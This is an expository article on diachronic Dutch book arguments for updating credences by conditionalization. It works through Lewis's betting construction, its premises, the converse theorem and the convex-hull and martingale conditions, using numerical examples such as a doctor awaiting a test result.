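# Diachronic Dutch book arguments for updating beliefs on new evidence

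## Credences, bets and rules for updating

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief in which beliefs come in degrees. A person's credence in a proposition is a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability at any one time and change by conditionalization as evidence comes in. Conditionalization means that when she learns E, she adopts the credences she already had on the supposition of E.

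One way to defend such demands is with an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's credences, that together lose her money however things turn out. A bookmaker can make all the bets at once if the agent breaks the axioms. If she instead departs from conditionalization, he needs a diachronic Dutch book, or Dutch strategy, in which he offers the bets at different times by a method fixed at the start. The best-known diachronic argument comes from David Lewis, and philosophers still disagree about how much it proves.

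### Fair prices and the one-time Dutch book

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. An agent with credence 0.4 in rain regards 40 cents as the fair price, meaning that she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. If the ticket pays $10, her fair price is $4. In general, the fair price is the credence times the stake, so a bet at that price has an expected gain of zero according to her credence.

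This is an idealization, since it assumes that every dollar is worth the same to her and that two bets that are fair separately are also fair together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 gambles but refuse to take both. The usual solution, also used below, is to let "dollars" stand for units of something she values at a constant rate.

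Under the probability axioms, no credence is below 0, and a tautology has credence 1. The third axiom, additivity, is that if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. By the Dutch book theorem, if someone's credences violate any of these axioms, some set of bets at her fair prices guarantees her a loss.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that Alder will win a horse race and 0.3 that Birch will, but only 0.5 that one or the other will. Additivity requires the last credence to be 0.6. A bookmaker sells her two tickets for 30 cents each, one that pays $1 if Alder wins and one that pays $1 if Birch wins. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if either horse wins. She has paid 60 cents and received 50.

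| Winner | Her tickets pay her | She pays the bookmaker | Net result for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Birch | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Another horse | $0 | $0 | −10 cents |

If her credence in "Alder or Birch" had been too high, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet. The bookmaker needs only one ticket to exploit a violation of any of the remaining axioms. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and will certainly have to pay out a dollar. An agent with a negative credence will pay someone to take a ticket, and may owe more if the ticket wins.

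John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955: if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the agent's fair prices guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the theorem would give little reason to obey the axioms, because people who obeyed them might be just as exposed to guaranteed losses. Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as guaranteed. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is a necessary truth but not a tautology, so an agent could satisfy the axioms as stated here, bet against it, and be certain to lose. One remedy is to strengthen the second axiom to cover all necessary truths.

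Frank Ramsey had the idea behind Dutch book arguments in 1926, when he remarked in passing that someone who broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". The Dutch book theorem and its converse are mathematical results, but the further claim that a person open to such a book is irrational is contested.

### Bets that are called off

Conditional credence can be explained in the same currency. Imagine a doctor waiting for the result of a test for an infection. Her credences over the four possibilities are these:

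| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Patient infected | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patient not infected | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Write H for "the patient is infected" and E for "the test is positive". Her credence in H is 0.4 and her credence in E is 0.5. The standard definition of conditional probability, which Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, adopts, is the ratio

P(H|E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

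For the doctor this comes to 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, start from the betting table instead. They take P(H|E) to be the fair price, q, of a ticket with a refund clause. If E and H are both true the ticket pays $1. If E is true and H false it pays nothing. If E is false the bet is off and the buyer gets q back. The ratio then follows as a theorem. The refund ticket has exactly the same payoffs as two ordinary tickets held together, one paying $1 if H and E are both true and one paying q if E is false. Their fair prices are P(H & E) and q × (1 − P(E)), so

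q = P(H & E) + q × (1 − P(E)),

and solving for q gives P(H & E) / P(E).

An agent who prices the refund ticket at any other figure is immediately open to a Dutch book. Suppose the doctor would pay 70 cents for it. The bookmaker sells it to her at that price and buys from her the two ordinary tickets that together match it, paying 30 cents for a $1 ticket on "infected and positive" and 35 cents for a ticket that pays 70 cents on a negative result. The tickets' payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 5 cents.

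### What bets made today leave open

The doctor's 0.6 is therefore a fact about her credences this morning, before the result is in. It is what she would now pay for a bet that stands only if the test is positive. Her fair price this afternoon, with a positive result in her hand, for a plain ticket on infection is a different quantity. Conditionalization is the demand that the second number equal the first. In the usual notation, with P_old for credences before the evidence and P_new for credences after it, the demand is

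P_new(H) = P_old(H|E).

The equation is not part of probability theory, though its two sides look so alike that it is easy to read it that way. Fuchs and Schack credit Ian Hacking with first pointing this out, and the converse theorem shows why no bets placed at a single time could establish the equation. Suppose the test comes back positive and the doctor moves to credence 0.9 in infection and 0.1 in its absence. Her morning credences obeyed the axioms, so no set of bets made in the morning guarantees her a loss. The same is true of her afternoon credences and bets made in the afternoon. The mismatch between 0.6 and 0.9 doesn't affect either set of bets, because the morning bets use only morning prices and the afternoon bets only afternoon prices. The same would hold if she had moved to 0.05.

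Fuchs and Schack describe a physicist who measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as a 0 or a 1. His initial credences treated the order of the digits as irrelevant, and he finds about as many zeros as ones, so his earlier conditional credences give close to even odds for the next digit. Then he notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he now wants to bet at 0.99 that the next digit will match too. The probability axioms allow him to hold the first set of credences before he notices the match and the second set afterward, whether or not he should make that change.

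The bookmaker has to trade at two times, but a loss over two trades is not in itself a sign of a fault. Suppose an investor buys 500 shares at $20, which he thinks is fair, changes his mind about the market overnight, and sells at $18, which he now thinks is fair. He has lost $1,000 without doing anything foolish. It would have been foolish to buy at $20 if he had been certain that he would think $18 was fair the next day. So a loss can be guaranteed from the start only if something is already fixed then about how the agent's credences will respond to what she learns.

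### Partitions, plans and conditionalization

An updating plan fixes this, and it needs a list of the things the agent might learn. A partition is a set of propositions E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true, such as "the test is positive" and "the test is negative". In the simplest learning situation, the agent has a positive credence in each member of a partition, and she will become certain of the true member and learn nothing beyond it.

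An updating plan is a function that assigns to each Eᵢ a complete new set of credences, Pᵢ, for her to adopt on learning Eᵢ. Conditionalization is the plan on which, for every Eᵢ and every proposition H,

Pᵢ(H) = P(H|Eᵢ) = P(H & Eᵢ) / P(Eᵢ).

For the doctor, this means a credence in infection of 0.6 after a positive result and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 after a negative one. Her plan has to include both figures, even though she will use only one. Textbook statements of the rule often mention only the earlier credences and the proposition learned, but a bookmaker who wants a guaranteed profit must also know how she would have updated on the other result.

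To apply the rule after a positive result, the doctor sets the "negative" column of her table to zero and scales up the "positive" column until it sums to 1, so 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4. The odds of infection within that column stay at three to two. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) summarizes the rule by saying that learning E fixes its probability at 1 and leaves the probabilities conditional on E as they were, a feature he calls rigidity.

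The condition that she learn nothing beyond Eᵢ matters. A common formulation has the agent conditionalize on the strongest proposition she becomes certain of, but Rescorla shows that this is too loose. Suppose someone starts with credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. A glimpse in dim light makes her certain that it is blue or green, and 99 per cent confident that it is green. "Blue or green" is the strongest proposition she is now certain of, but conditionalizing on it would give her credence 1/2 in each of the two colours and lose the evidence that favours green. Rescorla's remedy is to apply the rule only when the new certainty causes the whole change in her credences. Glimpses like this one need a more general rule, due to Richard Jeffrey, which does not require her to become certain of any one proposition.

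### Doing it, planning it and being disposed to it

Philosophers use the name "conditionalization" for at least three norms. The first says that when you learn E, your actual new credences should be your old ones conditional on E. The second says that before any evidence arrives, you should plan to update this way. The third says that you should be disposed to update this way on each thing you might learn, whether or not you have thought about it.

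A person can satisfy one of the norms on plans, dispositions and conduct while breaking another. If the doctor plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 on a positive result, but panics and adopts 0.9, she satisfies the norm on plans but breaks the norm on conduct. A colleague who has never considered the matter may have the right disposition from long practice. A third doctor might arrive at 0.6 by a lucky guess, with neither the plan nor the disposition. Deriving the norm on conduct from the norm on plans requires the extra premise that people should carry out their plans.

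Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, finds that various defences of conditionalization call it a "plan", "policy" or "strategy", mostly as labels for a mathematical function. Horowitz thinks that the choice of word matters, and that conditionalization is a good disposition to have but a bad plan to make. We naturally judge a plan by the results we expect if we carry it out, and for beliefs the relevant result is accuracy. Suppose that a friend is choosing a pet and likes you to be right. She will pick the red salamander if you believe she will, and the spotted one if you believe she will pick that. If you are undecided, she will toss a coin. You learn only that the pet is a salamander. The sensible credence in "red" seems to be one half, yet a plan to become certain of "red" would give you perfect accuracy, because your certainty would lead her to pick the red one. Horowitz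 takes this as evidence that assessing plans by their results is the wrong way to assess responses to evidence.

The objection has force when a belief affects its own chances of being true. The doctor's opinion doesn't cause infections, and in ordinary cases like hers the good plan and the good disposition are the same function. The existence of such a function matters more to the betting argument, because a bookmaker who knows it in advance can build his bets around it, whether the agent endorses it or merely happens to work that way. He can't exploit the mere fact that the doctor's credence went to 0.9, because he would have needed to know it before he offered the first bet. So the argument applies directly to plans and dispositions, and to conduct only through them.

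Lewis wrote the argument out in 1972 as a handout for a course. He recalled in a 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?* (online edition 2010) that he had supposed the argument was already well known, could not find it in print, and had to reconstruct it. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in "Conditionalization and Observation" (1973), with Lewis's permission and full credit to him. That article became the standard source, and Lewis's own text did not appear in print until 1999.

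## Lewis's argument against every rule but conditionalization

Lewis's theorem concerns an agent who is about to learn which member of a partition is true. Her credences obey the probability axioms, she gives every member a positive credence, and she has a plan for updating. If the plan is to respond to learning some member E by adopting a credence in some proposition H that differs from P(H|E), a bookmaker who knows the plan can make a diachronic Dutch book against her. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, calls the combination of her present prices and her updating plan her "epistemic strategy". The theorem is about this combination, and there may be nothing wrong with either part alone.

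The bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss even if the plan departs from conditionalization for only one proposition and one piece of evidence. The theorem also covers plans that assign too little credence to the evidence itself. Since P(E|E) is 1, an agent who plans to be only 95 per cent sure of E after learning E departs from conditionalization, and the bookmaker can use E in place of H.

### The four bets

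The doctor waiting for a test result has credence 0.5 that the test is positive (E) and credence 0.3 that it is positive and the patient is infected (E & H), so her P(H|E) is 0.6. Suppose she plans to have credence 0.2 in infection after a negative result and 0.4 after a positive one. Conditionalization requires the 0.2, but it requires 0.6 where she plans 0.4. Since 0.4 is also her credence in infection this morning, she is planning to ignore a positive result.

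She would now pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on infection that is called off if the test is negative. After a positive result, she will sell a $1 bet on infection for 40 cents. The bookmaker wants to sell to her at 60 cents and buy back at 40. He can't do this by selling her an ordinary ticket on infection this morning, because she would pay only 40 cents for it. He needs the conditional bet, which he can make, as before, by combining two ordinary tickets.

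He first sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is infected and the test is positive. Her credence that both are true is 0.3, so she pays 30 cents. He hopes to buy this ticket back cheaply.

He then sells her the refund, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the test is negative, for another 30 cents. She gets back everything she has spent so far if the test is negative, and if it is positive, she has in effect paid 60 cents for a $1 ticket on infection.

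If the test comes back positive, the bookmaker returns in the afternoon and buys a $1 ticket on infection from her at her new price of 40 cents. If the patient is infected, she owes him a dollar on that ticket, but her first morning ticket pays her a dollar, so the two cancel. She has bought at 60 cents and sold at 40, so she has lost 20 cents.

These three trades don't yet make a Dutch book, because she breaks even if the test is negative. So in the morning the bookmaker also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is positive. If it is positive, her profit on the ticket cuts her loss from 20 cents to 10. If it is negative, she loses the 10 cents she paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out the same four bets, describes this one as spreading the bookmaker's expected winnings so that he also profits when E is false.

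The table adds everything up from her side, in cents.

| | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three morning tickets | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Ticket on "infected and positive" | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket on "negative" | 0 | 0 | +60 |
| Extra ticket on "positive" | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Price she gets for the afternoon ticket | +40 | +40 | no sale |
| What she owes on the afternoon ticket | −100 | 0 | no sale |
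| Net result | −10 | −10 | −10 |

### The size of the loss

The same construction works for any figures. Write p for P(H|E), r for the credence in H that she plans to adopt on learning E, and d for the difference p − r, and suppose first that r is too low, so that d is positive. Her morning purchases are:

- a ticket paying 1 if H and E are both true, for p × P(E), which equals P(H & E);
- a ticket paying p if E is false, for p × (1 − P(E));
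- a ticket paying d if E is true, for d × P(E).

The first two prices add up to p, so she spends p + d × P(E) in all. If E is false, she gets back p. If E is true, she gets d from the extra ticket and r from the afternoon sale, which also add up to p, and the two tickets on H cancel. Either way she loses d × P(E), which for the doctor is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents on a $1 ticket.

If the planned credence is too high, the bookmaker swaps sides on the tickets that involve H and on the refund. Suppose the doctor plans to jump to 0.9 after a positive result. In the morning the bookmaker buys from her the $1 ticket on "infected and positive" and the 60-cent ticket on "negative", paying 30 cents for each. If the test is positive, he sells her a $1 ticket on infection for 90 cents. The payouts on the two infection tickets then cancel, so she has taken in 60 cents and paid 90, a loss of 30 cents. If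 the test is negative, she again breaks even. To make her lose either way, he also sells her in the morning, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays 30 cents if the test is positive. The morning trades now leave her 45 cents up. A negative result costs her 60 cents. After a positive one, she collects 30 cents from the extra ticket and pays 90 for the afternoon ticket. She ends 15 cents down in both cases.

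She buys the extra ticket on E whichever way her plan errs, because in both versions the trade on H hurts her only when E is true. The general formula is therefore

guaranteed loss = |P(H|E) − r| × P(E),

for tickets on H with a stake of 1. Skyrms gives the same result, with δ for the discrepancy. If E is improbable the loss is small, but the bookmaker can make up for that by raising the stakes. With a credence of 0.01 in E, the doctor's gap of 0.2 would cost her only a fifth of a cent per dollar of stake, and $50 tickets would bring the loss back to 10 cents.

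The formula also has a meaning apart from the bookmaker's arrangements. In the original case, the doctor plans in the morning to sell a $1 ticket on infection for 40 cents that afternoon if the test is positive. This has the same outcome as giving away, in the morning, a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is infected and the test is positive, in exchange for one that pays 40 cents if the test is positive. By her morning credences, the first ticket is worth 30 cents and the second is worth 20. She therefore already values the planned trade at minus 10 cents, although she plans to regard it as fair when the time comes. The three morning tickets have an expected gain of zero by the same credences, and they only turn the expected loss of 10 cents into a certain one. McNamara and Zhang's *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* quotes Lewis's description of such a person as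 holding "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

### The premises

The theorem is a piece of arithmetic and is not enough on its own to justify conditionalization. The full argument has five premises.

1. At each of the two times, the agent's credences fix the prices at which she will buy and sell bets.
2. She will learn exactly one member of a partition that is known in advance, and what she learns is true.
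3. Her plan gives one definite set of credences for each member of the partition, she will follow it, and the bookmaker knows it from the start.
4. The total value to her of bets that she accepts separately is the sum of their values.
5. A plan that leaves her open to a sure loss is irrational.

The conclusion is that every updating plan other than conditionalization is irrational. (That conditionalization itself escapes is a separate, converse theorem.)

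The argument assumes that the doctor's credences set her prices in all four trades. Her morning credences set the prices of the three tickets she buys before the result, and her planned credence sets the price of the ticket she sells afterward. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) states this assumption as a standing policy of accepting a bet if and only if its expected value by the agent's current credences is not negative. Rescorla considers the assumption legitimate because the policy is compatible with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

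The doctor is equally happy to refuse a fair bet, so Skyrms has the other party pay her a small premium on each trade. With a premium of 2 cents, each of her four trades is strictly favourable to her when she makes it. She collects 8 cents in premiums if the test is positive and 6 if it is negative, so she still loses 2 cents in the first case and 4 in the second.

The premise about learning ensures that the table covers every possible case. The extra ticket and the ticket on "negative" pay according to whether the test is positive, but the afternoon sale happens only if the doctor learns that it is. Her loss is therefore certain only if she learns of a positive result whenever there is one. Suppose the laboratory sometimes sent no report before the afternoon's betting ended. The doctor would still sell a ticket on infection for 40 cents, but the bookmaker would not know whether to buy it.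 If he didn't buy it, and the test was positive and the patient infected, she would collect $1.20 on morning tickets that cost her 70 cents. If he bought it, and the test was negative and the patient not infected, she would finish 30 cents ahead.

Requiring the evidence to be true rules out the opposite mismatch, in which she becomes certain of a positive result that never occurred. Learning is called factive when the agent becomes certain only of things that are true. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* describes Lewis's theorem as tailored to factive formulations of the rule.

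Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, instead divides the assumptions about learning into three: the evidence comes as a proposition learned with certainty, the propositions the doctor might learn form a partition, and she already has an opinion about each of them. The last assumption matters because three of the tickets mention E, and she needs a credence in E, or in a combination that includes it, before she can price them. According to Pettigrew, Lewis took all three assumptions to hold whenever anyone learns anything. A reader who disagrees can limit the argument to cases where they plainly hold, such as stepping on a digital scale or counting the spots on a ladybird.

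The bookmaker needs the doctor to have a definite plan because he must choose the direction and size of his morning bets before the result is in. He needs to know whether a positive result will leave her above or below 0.6, but he doesn't strictly need the exact figure. If he knew only that it would leave her at 0.4 or lower, the same tickets would cost her at least 10 cents.

Suppose instead that after a positive result she will toss a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.8. If a bookmaker prepares for 0.4, she may adopt 0.8 instead. If he then buys his ticket on infection at her new price, she makes a net gain of 30 cents. If he makes no afternoon trade, she gains 50 cents if the patient is infected and loses 50 if not. He has the same problem in reverse if he prepares for 0.8. Pettigrew calls the ban on such plans Deterministic Updating, and shows that the standard version of Lewis's argument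 relies on it.

Each trade is fair by itself, and the loss appears only in the total on the bottom line of the table. That total counts against her given the premise that values add up. Pettigrew makes the premise hold in the usual way, by counting outcomes in something that the agent values at a constant rate.

McNamara and Zhang point out that Lewis, in combining the bets, also assumes that a plan to bet after learning E has the same outcome as a package of ordinary bets made beforehand, as in the exchange of a 30-cent ticket for a 20-cent one above. They accept this assumption for plain factual statements but dispute it for some statements that contain "if".

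Their example is a fair die that someone has already rolled. You have credence 1/2 that it landed on an even number, and 1/3 that, if it landed on a low number (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2. You then learn that the number was even. You seem entitled to be certain that if the number was low, it was 2, since 2 is the only low even number. Conditionalization does not allow this. Your earlier credence that the number was even *and* that it was 2 if low can't have been more than 1/3. Conditionalization divides that by 1/2, your earlier credence that the number was even, so your new credence can be at most 2/3. If you make the natural judgment, then, you seem vulnerable to Lewis's bets.

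McNamara and Zhang reply that you may have been certain from the start that if the number was even, then if it was low, it was 2. In that case you have reason to deny that a bet made after learning "even" could lose, and from your point of view the planned bet is a different transaction from the package. They defend a more general updating rule for such cases. It agrees with conditionalization for statements that contain no conditionals, such as "The patient is infected", so the doctor's 10 cents are unaffected.

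So far, the argument shows only that the doctor would be sure to lose money to this bookmaker. To conclude that her plan is irrational, even when no bookmaker is around, we also need the premise that a plan open to such a loss is irrational. Constructing the bets does not require this premise.

### What the bookmaker needs to know

If the bookmaker knew more than the doctor, her loss would not show that her credences were badly arranged. Someone who had seen the laboratory's report at noon could take money from any doctor still waiting for it, however well she updated. If he knew the result was negative, he could buy a $1 ticket on "negative" from her for 50 cents, and she would lose because she didn't yet know the result.

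Lewis's bookmaker has no such advantage. In the morning he uses her own credences and plan, and he is as ignorant of the test result as she is. The three tickets he sells are the same whichever way the test turns out. In the afternoon he needs to know whether the test was positive, but by then she knows this too. He never needs to know whether the patient is infected, since his tickets on infection cancel. He also doesn't need to detect her state of mind in the afternoon, because he already knows from her plan what her price will be after a positive result. Rescorla therefore holds that an agent who follows a rule other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss even if nobody has infallible access to anyone's credences.

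Skyrms considers a bookmaker who starts with exactly the same credences as the agent and updates by conditionalization. In the doctor's case, this bookmaker values a $1 ticket on infection at 60 cents after a positive result, which matches her own morning credence in infection given that result, so he is glad to buy the ticket from her for 40 cents. They have the same evidence and differ only in how they respond to a positive test. The doctor could have drawn up the table of bets herself before the first trade.

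## The converse theorem and the rules that avoid a sure loss

Like the one-time Dutch book theorem, Lewis's theorem needs a converse showing that a conditionalizer is safe from a sure loss. Alan Hájek (2009), in an article also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares an argument without a converse to a warning that people who violate some norm will eventually die, which is true, but also true of people who obey it.

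Hájek had also pointed out, in 2005, that fair bets can guarantee a gain to someone who plans to break the rule. Every bet at a fair price has two sides, and if the bookmaker swapped sides on all four of his trades with the doctor who plans a credence of 0.4, she would gain 10 cents however things turned out. No set of fair bets can guarantee a conditionalizer a gain, since the same bets with the sides swapped would guarantee her a loss. If people should follow the rule to avoid guaranteed losses, then by the same reasoning they should break it to get guaranteed gains. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, had already imagined a bettor who "for whatever reason" runs a Dutch book in reverse and makes his victim rich.

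Hájek repairs the argument by considering bets that are fair *or better*, since an agent who accepts a ticket at its fair price will also accept it at a lower one. Suppose a doctor who conditionalizes has credence 0.4 in "infected" and 0.6 in "not infected". If someone offers her a $1 ticket on the first for 30 cents and a $1 ticket on the second for 50 cents, she buys both and is certain to gain 20 cents. Since everyone can now make a guaranteed gain, such gains are no reason to abandon conditionalization. If the converse theorem holds, only agents who violate conditionalization can be made to suffer a guaranteed loss.

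### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Skyrms published the converse theorem for conditionalization in 1987. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms summarizes why it holds. A bettor who trades with a conditionalizer on two days could have achieved the same payoff by betting only on the first day.

A doctor who plans, as she should, to have credence 0.6 in infection after a positive result will sell a $1 ticket on infection for 60 cents in the afternoon if the result is positive. As before, the planned sale has the same outcome as a morning exchange in which she gives up a ticket that pays $1 on "infected and positive" and receives one that pays 60 cents on "positive". This time both tickets are worth 30 cents to her, so the bookmaker can make the exchange in the morning at her fair prices. A two-stage Dutch book against her would therefore amount to a Dutch book made entirely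 in the morning. If her morning credences obey the axioms, the one-time converse theorem rules that out.

The same conclusion follows from expected values. A "world" specifies everything the bets depend on, so the doctor's table has four worlds. Let X(w) be her total gain or loss in world w from the morning bets, and Yᵢ(w) her gain or loss from the bets the bookmaker offers after she learns Eᵢ.

1. The morning bets are fair by her morning credences, so the sum of P(w) × X(w) over all worlds is 0.
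2. After learning Eᵢ, she has credences P(w|Eᵢ). The afternoon bets are fair by these, so the sum of P(w|Eᵢ) × Yᵢ(w) is 0.
3. Seen from the morning, the bets in step 2 take place only if Eᵢ is true. Their expected value by her morning credences is therefore P(Eᵢ) times the sum in step 2, which is again 0.
4. The whole package, morning and afternoon together, has an expected value of 0 by her morning credences.
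5. An expected value is a weighted average of the results in the different worlds. If every result were a loss, the average would be negative. So the package cannot lose in every world.

The proof uses conditionalization in the third step. That step fails for the doctor who plans 0.4, because her afternoon sale is worth minus 10 cents by her morning credences. If some of the bets are better than fair, "0" becomes "0 or more" in the first four steps, and the conclusion still follows.

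The proof relies on several restrictions:

- Her morning credences obey the probability axioms.
- She might learn only finitely many things, she gives each of them a positive credence, and she learns the true one.
- The bookmaker makes finitely many bets at each time.
- He knows no more than she does when he makes his afternoon offers, so the offers depend only on what she has learned.
- The value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values, and placing a bet doesn't affect what happens.

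Hájek notes that any converse theorem needs a condition like the first. Someone who conditionalizes perfectly but violates additivity is still open to a Dutch book, so a theorem that following one norm protects people from Dutch books must assume that they follow the other norms too.

Without the restriction on what the bookmaker knows, even a conditionalizer could suffer a sure loss. Suppose he will know by the afternoon whether the patient is infected. In the morning he sells her, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the test is positive and the patient is not infected. Her credence in that combination is 0.2, so the price is fair. If the combination occurs, he offers her a second ticket in the afternoon, for 60 cents, that pays $1 if the patient is infected. She thinks this price is fair too, so she spends her 60-cent winnings on a worthless ticket. If the combination does not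 occur, she wins nothing and he offers no second ticket. She loses 12 cents either way.

The limit to finitely many bets has a different reason. Hájek retells an example in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. She is better off taking any given piece than leaving it, but taking them all is the worst thing she can do. The same can happen with infinitely many bets. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2018), ignores infinite books because the expected value of an infinite sum of bets need not equal the sum of their expected values.

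The theorem also doesn't rule out bets that can lose an agent money and can't win her any. If she has credence 0 in some world, she will sell a ticket on that world for nothing. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2013 blog post by Pettigrew, gives a stronger converse that excludes such bets, which holds only if she gives every world a positive credence. Rescorla, following Hájek, doesn't think these bets are a sign of irrationality, since the agent is certain that the loss will not occur.

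### The convex-hull condition

The theorem and its converse leave conditionalization as the only safe plan when the agent learns the true member of a partition. A more general theorem shows where this result comes from. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, starts with the agent's present credences P and a finite list of the credences she may come to have, P₁, …, Pₙ, without assuming anything about how she gets from one to the other. Suppose that any world is compatible with any item on the list. A sure loss must then be a loss for every combination of a world and a set of later credences. Pettigrew proves that the agent is open to one if and only if she violates the convex-hull condition, which is that for some weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative and together summing to 1,

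P = λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ.

The weights have to be the same for every proposition. In the doctor's case, the credences are as follows.

| | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative, infected | Negative, not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After a negative result | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After a positive result, if she conditionalizes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
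| After a positive result, if she plans 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

An equal mixture of the second and third rows gives the first, so the conditionalizing plan satisfies the condition. The other plan does not, because the last row would need a weight of 3/4 to give the 0.3 in the first column but a weight of 1/3 to give the 0.2 in the second.

We can see why a violation leads to a sure loss by treating each row as a point in four-dimensional space. The mixtures of two points form the line segment between them, and the mixtures of several points form a solid shape without dents or holes, called their convex hull. If the morning point lies outside the hull, a flat surface fits between them, by the separating hyperplane theorem. This surface corresponds to a list of four numbers, one for each world, which we can read as the payouts of a bundle of tickets. The bundle's fair price is the sum of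 its payouts, each multiplied by the credence in that world. Because the surface separates the point from the hull, this price is higher in the morning than under any of the later credences. The bookmaker sells the agent the bundle in the morning and buys it back for less in the afternoon. The payouts cancel, and the agent loses the difference between the two prices.

The three tickets that Lewis's bookmaker sells the doctor in the morning make up such a bundle. Together they pay $1.20 if the test is positive and the patient infected, 20 cents if it is positive and the patient uninfected, and 60 cents if it is negative. She pays 70 cents for them. By her planned credences, the bundle will be worth 60 cents to her after either result. The bookmaker can instead sell it at 68 cents and buy it back at 62, which still makes 6 cents while both trades look strictly favourable to her.

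For the other half of the theorem, suppose the condition holds with weights λ₁, …, λₙ. Imagine a lottery that first picks one of the later credence functions, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then picks a world using that function. The overall probability of each world then equals the agent's morning credence in it, so the morning bets have an expected value of 0 in this lottery. The afternoon bets do too, because each set is fair by the later credence function it goes with. The total therefore has an expected value of 0, so it can't be a loss for every combination of world and later credence function. The agent need not believe that the lottery takes place, because the weights are only a device in the proof.

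A person can be open to a sure loss even if each of her credences lies between its possible later values. Suppose that this morning a traveller has credence 0.3 that her flight will be cancelled and 0.6 that her train will be, but by tonight she will be certain either that both are cancelled or that neither is. Both credences lie between 0 and 1, but no single weighting of the two possible outcomes gives both 0.3 and 0.6. For 60 cents, a bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the train is cancelled, and for 30 cents he buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if the flight is cancelled. Tonight she will price the two tickets equally, at either $1 or nothing, so he can undo both trades at no net cost, and she will have lost 30 cents.

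### Adding certainty

If the laboratory is always right, some combinations of worlds and later credences cannot occur, and the convex-hull condition is no longer enough to protect the doctor from a sure loss. Suppose she plans to be only 95 per cent sure of whichever result she receives, while keeping her credences conditional on each result as they were. Her morning credences still meet the condition, because they are an equal mixture of her two possible afternoon states. But the bookmaker can wait for the result and then buy from her, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if that result is true. She loses 5 cents in either case. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses the same trade to show that, when the evidence is always true, the betting argument alone is enough to require certainty in it. If reports can be false, the bookmaker can lose on that trade, and certainty has to be assumed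 as part of how the agent learns.

Either way, conditionalization now follows quickly. Suppose each Pⱼ gives credence 1 to its own member Eⱼ of the partition, and therefore 0 to all the others. In the weighted average for Eⱼ, only the term for Pⱼ survives, so P(Eⱼ) = λⱼ. For the same reason P(H & Eⱼ) = λⱼ × Pⱼ(H). Dividing the second equation by the first, where P(Eⱼ) is positive, gives

Pⱼ(H) = P(H & Eⱼ) / P(Eⱼ) = P(H|Eⱼ).

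Pettigrew credits Bas van Fraassen with this derivation of conditionalization from the averaging condition. The derivation does not require Eⱼ to be true, and the argument for conditionalizing on false evidence depends on this.

The derivation also requires the weights to be the agent's own probabilities for the different things she may learn. The convex-hull condition then becomes the martingale condition, under which her present credence in any proposition must equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. She can expect her credence in infection to change, but not to rise or fall on average. For the doctor who conditionalizes, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, her morning credence. The doctor who plans 0.4 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one expects an average of 0.3, so in the morning she already expects her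 credence to fall on average.

The condition has to hold for every proposition. A doctor who planned a credence of 0.5 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one would also have an average of 0.4, but she would lose 5 cents on Lewis's bets. Her plan violates the condition for "infected and positive", because her credence in that proposition is 0.3 this morning but the average she expects is only 0.25.

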